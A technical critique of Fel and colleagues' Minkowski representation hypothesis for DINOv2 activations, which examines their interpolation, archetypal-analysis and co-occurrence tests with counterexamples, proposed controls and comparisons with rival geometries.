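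Fel and colleagues claim less than the phrase "multi-head attention realizes MRH" in the title of their proposition might suggest. They say that they have not identified the tiles of individual heads or the mechanisms behind them, and that their evidence is observational and comes from one model. They report systematic departures from the LRH but do not claim that their results contradict it. For later work, they predict, among other things, that codes should show a separate block for each head and that the subspaces of different heads should combine additively.

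## How far the evidence supports the Minkowski hypothesis

The published definition of the Minkowski representation hypothesis (MRH) has three conditions, and Fel and colleagues report one test for each. All three tests use tokens from the last layer of one DINOv2 model, computed on ImageNet's validation images. Fel and colleagues call the results evidence compatible with the hypothesis, not proof of it, and warn that other geometries could produce similar patterns. Points spread evenly around a circle, for example, would pass all three tests, although a circle has no corners and is not convex.

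### Straight lines between tokens

The first condition is that the activations form a Minkowski sum of polytopes. To test this, Fel and colleagues compare the straight line between two tokens with the shortest path through a graph that connects each token to its nearest neighbours. The straight line soon moves away from the data, while the path through the graph stays close to it. They count this as evidence for the hypothesis because, on their account, tokens differ by sums of small steps along the faces of each head's polytope, and such a sum can look curved in the full space.

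However, a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex. Let $p+q$ and $p'+q'$ be two points of $P \oplus Q$. A point on the line between them is

$$(1-t)(p+q) + t(p'+q') = \big[(1-t)p + tp'\big] + \big[(1-t)q + tq'\big].$$

The first bracket is a point of $P$ and the second is a point of $Q$, so the whole line lies in the sum and a route need not follow the faces. If the activations filled a Minkowski sum, every point on the line would be a possible activation. The result therefore counts against the first condition as written.

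A weaker version of the hypothesis could still hold. In a revised preprint, Fel and colleagues add that different inputs may select different tiles, which makes the activations a union of sums, and such a union need not be convex. Suppose one tile is the segment from the origin to $(1,0)$, another is the segment from the origin to $(0,1)$, and every token uses only one of them. The straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ leaves the data, because its midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ needs both tiles, while a path through the origin stays on the data. This matches the test result, but the formal definition in the revised preprint still equates the activations with the full sum.

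The activations could also have a convex shape but fill it unevenly. If most tokens lie near the edges of a triangle, a line across the middle is far from any observed token even though it stays inside the triangle. The test then measures where tokens are common rather than which activations are possible.

Sparse cones explain the result equally well. If two tokens each have eight active atoms and share none, their midpoint has sixteen, so it falls outside the set of eight-atom combinations. If the data lie on a circle, the midpoint of two opposite points also falls outside the data, at the centre, while a path through neighbours follows the circumference.

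The comparison also favours the graph because every joint of its path is a real token, so no point on the path is more than half a hop from the data. A useful baseline would draw the same number of artificial tokens from a known Minkowski sum and measure both routes there. The graph's settings matter too. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023), which uses similar graphs to study whether the activations of a class form a convex region, notes that the graph links distant points when there are too few points, and can break into pieces when each point has too few neighbours.

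The same paper also has a measure that does not depend on how densely the data fill the space. It takes pairs of activations that the network assigns to the same class, places ten equally spaced points on the segment between each pair, and runs them through the remaining layers. Doing this at an earlier layer of DINOv2 would show whether the later layers treat points away from the data as sensible intermediate cases.

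### Ten archetypes per image

The second condition is that each activation is a sum of convex mixtures from a few active tiles. Fel and colleagues test the simplest case, a single tile, which is archetypal analysis. About ten archetypes per image reconstruct the tokens at least as well as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They find this striking because archetypal analysis puts strict constraints on both its codes and its archetypes.

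The archetypes have a large advantage, though. The analysis fits ten new ones to each image, while the SAE reconstructs all images from one dictionary. Ten archetypes for each of the 50,000 validation images would make 500,000 vectors, compared with 32,000 atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary. The MRH also requires archetypes that all images share, since otherwise the "rabbit" of one photograph has no connection to the "rabbit" of another. A more relevant test would learn archetypes from one set of images and use them to reconstruct the tokens of different images.

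A good fit also doesn't show that convexity matters. All mixtures of ten archetypes lie in a flat set of at most nine dimensions. PCA with an average and nine components finds the nine-dimensional flat set with the smallest squared error and lets reconstructions lie anywhere in it, so it always fits the same tokens at least as well as ten archetypes do. The test confirms that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions, which the PCA maps had already suggested.

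The gap in error between archetypes and PCA would be more informative. If an image's tokens filled a polytope with ten corners, ten archetypes would have no more error than PCA with nine components. For a rounded shape the archetypes would do worse, but perhaps not by much. For example, projecting a circle onto an inscribed regular ten-sided polygon preserves 99.9 per cent of the variance. A small gap is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the shape has corners.

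Fel and colleagues also find it remarkable that ten archetypes are enough, because in high dimensions a random point almost never lies in the convex hull of a few samples. But the algorithm chooses the archetypes to fit the tokens, and a mixture of archetypes only has to come near each token. If the tokens vary mostly in nine dimensions or fewer, the other 759 dimensions hardly affect the error. The comparison with random points in 768 dimensions again shows only that the tokens are not spread through the whole space.

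The single-tile case also omits the Minkowski sum. The invented rabbit code has three animal archetypes, three positions and two depths. If these tiles extend in independent directions, their sum has $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ corners but only $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$ dimensions. For an exact fit, archetypal analysis needs all 18 corners, a code with separate tiles needs eight archetypes, and PCA needs an average and five components. The MRH therefore predicts that separate tiles should fit better than a single hull with the same number of archetypes. Comparing these two models on unseen images would test the new part of the hypothesis.

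### Blocks in the codes

The third condition requires the archetypes' co-occurrence matrix, $Z^\top Z$, to have blocks that match the tiles. Fel and colleagues compute this matrix from archetypal codes, reorder it with a clustering algorithm, and find bright blocks along the diagonal, which they interpret as groups of archetypes that work together. The revised preprint still cites the blocks as support, although its definition no longer includes the condition.

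Clustering puts archetypes that occur together next to one another, so it tends to produce bright squares in the reordered matrix whatever the data. On the circle, each token lies close to an edge of the ten-sided polygon and mixes the two archetypes at the ends of that edge. If a clustering algorithm cuts the ring of ten archetypes into two groups of five, eight of the ten neighbouring pairs end up inside a group, so the matrix has two bright squares even though the circle has no tiles.

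The published account includes no null model, which would run the same test on data without tiles. One could replace an image's tokens with random vectors that have the same average and covariance, fit ten archetypes to them, and apply the same clustering. If these artificial tokens gave equally clear blocks, the original blocks would add nothing to what PCA already shows. A simpler check would use half of the tokens to order the archetypes and the other half to draw the matrix, so that the clustering could not produce blocks from chance patterns.

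Some blocks may come from the layout of a photograph. Tokens on a rabbit and tokens on the grass around it probably use different archetypes, which produces a block for each. If the matrix combines several images with separately fitted archetypes, it must also have a block for each image, because no token can use another image's archetypes.

Even genuine blocks would suggest a union of separate convex hulls rather than a Minkowski sum. In archetypal analysis, a token's weights add up to one over all the archetypes, not within each group. If the blocks were perfect, each token would take all its weight from a single block and lie in that block's hull. In a Minkowski sum, each token would be the sum of one point from each of several hulls.

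A filled square is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, yet it would fail the block test. Suppose a point's horizontal and vertical positions, $u$ and $w$, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the archetypes are the four corners, with weights $uw$, $u(1-w)$, $(1-u)w$ and $(1-u)(1-w)$. The average squared weight of a corner is $4/36$. The average product of two weights is $2/36$ for corners that share a side and $1/36$ for opposite corners. Each corner co-occurs equally with both of its neighbours, so no ordering separates the four into two blocks.

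### Random vectors also form polytopes

Earlier work on language models appears to support polytopes, but it raises the same problem of missing controls. A study by Park and colleagues, which Fel and colleagues cite, found that categories of concepts form polytopes in language models. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues dispute its conclusions in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, showing that random data can produce similar results.

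The reason is probably geometric. Four vectors form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, whether they represent related concepts such as "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" or unrelated ones such as "mammal", "Tuesday", "violin" and "beige". A simplex is the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. In 768 dimensions it can have up to 769 corners, and any number of random points up to that limit almost always form one.

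Larger sets behave similarly. If we draw 32,000 vectors with 768 independent standard normal entries each, the dot product of any vector $x$ with itself is about 768, while its dot product with any of the others is almost never above 180. No other vector extends as far in the direction of $x$, so $x$ can't be a mixture of the others. Nearly every random set of this size therefore consists entirely of extreme points. Finding that all archetypes are extreme points is thus no evidence that they are meaningful landmarks, unless archetypes for real categories differ measurably from those for random groups.

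### Can the tiles be recovered?

Fel and colleagues argue that if the MRH is true, a layer's activations alone generally cannot determine the tiles. Their proof uses support functions. The support function of a set $C$ measures how far the set extends in each direction $u$:

$$h_C(u) = \max_{x \in C}\; u \cdot x .$$

Support functions add under Minkowski sums, so $h_{P \oplus Q} = h_P + h_Q$. The proof takes any non-negative support function $s$ smaller than $h_X$ and treats the remainder $h_X - s$ as the support function of another convex set. Infinitely many choices of $s$ would then give infinitely many decompositions.

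The remainder need not be a support function, however. Every support function $h$ satisfies $h(u+v) \le h(u) + h(v)$. Take the triangle $T$ with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and subtract the support function of its bottom edge. The remainder is

$$g(u) = \max(0, u_1, u_2) - \max(0, u_1),$$

which is 0 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(-1,0)$ but 1 at their sum, $(0,1)$. No convex set has $g$ as its support function, so the triangle is not the sum of its bottom edge and something else.

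The triangle $T$ splits only into smaller copies of itself, possibly shifted, and single points, which only shift the set. The edges of a sum of polygons come from the edges of the parts, so each part can have edges only in the triangle's three directions. A polygon's edges must also close up, and with three directions this is possible only if all three edges shrink by the same factor.

The example in the paper shows a similarly mild ambiguity. Fel and colleagues write a rectangle as the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, then cut the horizontal segment into two shorter ones. The cut can be made anywhere, so there are infinitely many decompositions, but the pieces all point in the same direction and a reader would interpret them the same way. They also claim that even simple polytopes are sums of segments with varying directions. But every segment in such a sum must be parallel to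 an edge of the polytope, and the total length in each direction is fixed, so only the cuts can vary.

In higher dimensions, a typical polytope is not a Minkowski sum of different tiles. The convex hull of random points normally has only triangles as its two-dimensional faces, and by a standard result in convex geometry, such polytopes split only into scaled copies of themselves.

The conclusion of the flawed proof is nevertheless true for some sums. Add $T$ to its mirror image $-T$, which has corners $(0,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The result is a hexagon with corners $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The same hexagon is a sum of three segments:

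$$T \oplus (-T) = \tfrac12[-a,a] \,\oplus\, \tfrac12[-b,b] \,\oplus\, \tfrac12[-e,e], \qquad a = (1,0),\; b = (0,1),\; e = (1,-1).$$

Here $\tfrac12[-a,a]$ is the segment from $-a/2$ to $a/2$. The equation holds because both sides have the same support function. In direction $u$, the support function of the two triangles' sum is the largest of the numbers $0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ minus the smallest. For the sum of the segments, it is $\tfrac12(|u_1| + |u_2| + |u_1 - u_2|)$. These are equal because half the sum of the absolute pairwise differences of any three numbers is the largest minus the smallest.

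With the triangles, we would interpret the model as having two properties that each mix three archetypes, perhaps an animal (rabbit, cat or fox) and a texture (fluffy, smooth or striped). With the segments, it would have three properties that each vary between two extremes. Both decompositions use six archetypes and reach exactly the same activations, so a perfect fit isn't enough to choose between them, as with non-negative matrix factorisation.

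Even if we knew the tiles, we could not always determine the codes. The centre of the hexagon is $t + (-t)$ for every point $t$ of the triangle, so a token there could be pure rabbit with one texture or pure cat with another.

The distribution of activations can provide more information than the shape alone. If the contributions are uniform and independent, the variance along the first axis is $1/9$ for two triangles and $1/6$ for three segments. A large sample would easily distinguish these cases, but only because of assumptions about the weights that are not part of the MRH.

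The positions of landmarks are also ambiguous. Adding a vector $t$ to every archetype of one tile and subtracting it from every archetype of another leaves the sum unchanged, so the data determine only the displacement of "rabbit" from "cat" and "fox", not its position in activation space. Tiles that can be inactive must contain zero, which limits the possible shifts but usually still allows many. Displacements between archetypes are directions, so the MRH retains more of a role for directions than its contrast between landmarks and directions suggests.

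### What per-head outputs could add

Fel and colleagues suggest using signals from inside the network, such as attention weights and the outputs of individual heads. In the hexagon example, if one head's outputs fill the triangle $T$ and another's fill $-T$, a researcher who records them separately would see two triangles and could rule out the three segments.

For a single attention layer, the model's weights may be enough to resolve the ambiguity of Minkowski sums. Each of the 12 heads has a 64 × 768 output matrix, and stacking these vertically gives a 768 × 768 matrix. If this matrix is invertible, as square matrices typically are, one can compute every head's output from the layer's total.

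This also makes one of the MRH's predictions, that the subspaces of different heads combine additively, less informative. When the stacked matrix is invertible, the heads of one layer write to independent subspaces whatever the model has learned.

The residual stream is harder to separate because, after 12 layers, it is the sum of contributions from 144 heads, 12 feed-forward networks and the original token, all in 768 dimensions. No matrix inverse can recover the individual contributions from this sum, but a program can save each one while the model runs.

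Even with all the contributions saved, heads may not correspond to tiles. One head may carry both colour and texture, and several heads may contribute to the same property. The value vectors also change from image to image, so a researcher would still have to test whether a head's outputs across many images fit a hull with few corners. That test would need the same comparisons with PCA and random vectors as the test on whole tokens.

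### Steering towards an archetype

Steering means changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour. In the usual method, one adds a concept vector $v$ to an activation $x$ and obtains $x + \alpha v$, where a larger $\alpha$ gives a stronger push. If concepts are landmarks, one should instead move towards an archetype $d$ and stop there:

$$(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha d, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

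Fel and colleagues predict that the effect of steering has a strict maximum at the archetype. They illustrate this with a schematic figure in which closeness to the archetype rises and then falls along the usual path, but only rises along the path towards the archetype.

The figure shows that a straight path passing near a point first gets closer to it and then moves away, which is true of any point in any space. The prediction that matters is about the model's behaviour. The paper supports it by citing other studies, in which the benefit of steering with SAE atoms levels off or reverses when the steering is too strong.

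A transformer's LayerNorm can make the effect of steering level off even without a landmark. Suppose $x$ and $v$ are perpendicular, have the same length, and each have entries that average to zero. After LayerNorm, only the direction of $x + \alpha v$ matters. Its cosine with $v$ is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which is 0.71 for $\alpha = 1$, 0.98 for $\alpha = 5$ and 0.995 for $\alpha = 10$, so pushing further changes almost nothing. By then the token's original content has nearly vanished, which could also explain why strong steering makes outputs worse. To separate the explanations, one could also steer along random directions and check whether the effect levels off at the archetype or at a certain ratio between the push and the token's length.

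The choice of output also matters, because a linear readout applied directly to the steered token gives the score $w \cdot x + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. Any levelling-off must come from later layers or from a final step such as a softmax.

The closest experiment, in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), is on language models. It divides activation space into regions and steers by moving an activation towards a region's centre, with the same formula as above. The paper reports that this works better than SAE steering in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and for agreement with the intended concept. This supports treating some concepts as places instead of directions. However, the method steers towards centres, not corners, and has no separate tiles.

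The formula also fits the MRH poorly. At $\alpha = 1$ it replaces the entire activation with the target. If a token is the sum of an animal, a colour and a texture, moving it all the way to "rabbit" should change only the animal. If $y$ is the token's current animal mixture, the steered activation should be $x + \alpha\,(d_{\text{rabbit}} - y)$. Shifting the animal tile moves $d_{\text{rabbit}}$ and $y$ by the same vector, so the displacement between them is well defined even if the archetype's position is not. This is still steering along a direction, but the direction differs between tokens and there is a natural stopping point at $\alpha = 1$. Testing it would first require reliable estimates of the tiles.

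Golechha and colleagues call for a framework that measures both how well a vector explains a concept and how well it steers the model. The evidence for the MRH so far concerns only reconstruction and the arrangement of tokens.

### Rival geometries

Several other descriptions fit the three tests at least as well as the MRH. The table shows what each would lead one to expect.

| Geometry | Do straight lines leave the data? | Do ten archetypes fit one image? | Are there blocks after clustering? |
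|---|---|---|---|
| One Minkowski sum, densely filled | no | if the sum has few corners | not in general |
| Union of sums with few active tiles | yes | if the image uses few tiles | possibly |
| Sparse cones | yes | if the image uses few atoms | if atoms occur in groups |
| Curved surface of low dimension | yes | if it bends gently | yes, from neighbouring archetypes |
| Separate regions, each with its own directions | yes | if the image covers few regions | yes, from the regions |

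Curved surfaces suit properties that vary continuously. Hue and the orientation of a line both return to their starting values after a full turn, so a model might place them on closed loops. A polytope can approximate a loop with many archetypes, but most of these would be arbitrary points along it. Changing the number of archetypes or the random initialization should move these points around the loop, whereas archetypes at real corners should stay in place.

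Shafran and colleagues use separate regions, in a model called a mixture of factor analysers. Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a few directions, the rows of a matrix $W_k$, and an activation in the region is

$$x \approx \mu_k + z_k W_k ,$$

plus noise, where the entries of $z_k$ can have either sign. They trained such models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region on the residual streams of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "in" in different contexts. Others covered broad topics such as films, with local directions that separated genres. Concepts like emotions spread over several neighbouring regions. In Gemma, more regions meant a larger share of narrow ones, while in Llama most stayed broad even with 32,000.

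This model is also ambiguous, because rotating the directions within a region gives the same distribution of activations. The data therefore determine a subspace but not its axes, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the subspace as a whole.

In the revised preprint, Fel and colleagues list these mixtures among the methods that keep activations in the convex hull of a learned dictionary. That is true only of the centres, which the model weights with probabilities that add up to one when an activation may belong to several regions. The local offsets can be negative and have no upper limit, so adding them can move the result outside the hull of the centres in any direction.

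Testing models on combinations absent during fitting could distinguish sums from separate regions. Suppose researchers fit each model to tokens from brown rabbits and white foxes, then test it on white rabbits. A sum can combine its existing rabbit and white archetypes. A mixture of regions may need a new region, unless the local directions of an existing one include the change of colour. A sparse cone would represent the new combination as easily as a Minkowski sum, so the test would favour additive descriptions in general rather than the MRH specifically.

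Convex class regions are compatible with almost every candidate, because a linear classifier produces them regardless of the shape of the activations below it. The measurements in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* are more informative at earlier layers, where several non-linear steps separate the activations from the prediction. Even there, a convex region for "rabbit" would not imply that the region has corners, or that the network adds points in that region to points in a colour region.

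Distinguishing the MRH from the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the hardest part, and Fel and colleagues call the MRH a refinement of the LRH in the revised preprint. The two differ when a tile has three or more archetypes, because the MRH fixes the sum of their weights, while a cone allows all the weights to rise together. One could test this by fitting a dictionary without the fixed-sum constraint, searching for groups of atoms whose total weight stays nearly constant whenever the group is active, and checking whether the same groups appear in new images. Groups of randomly chosen atoms with similar activity would serve as the control.
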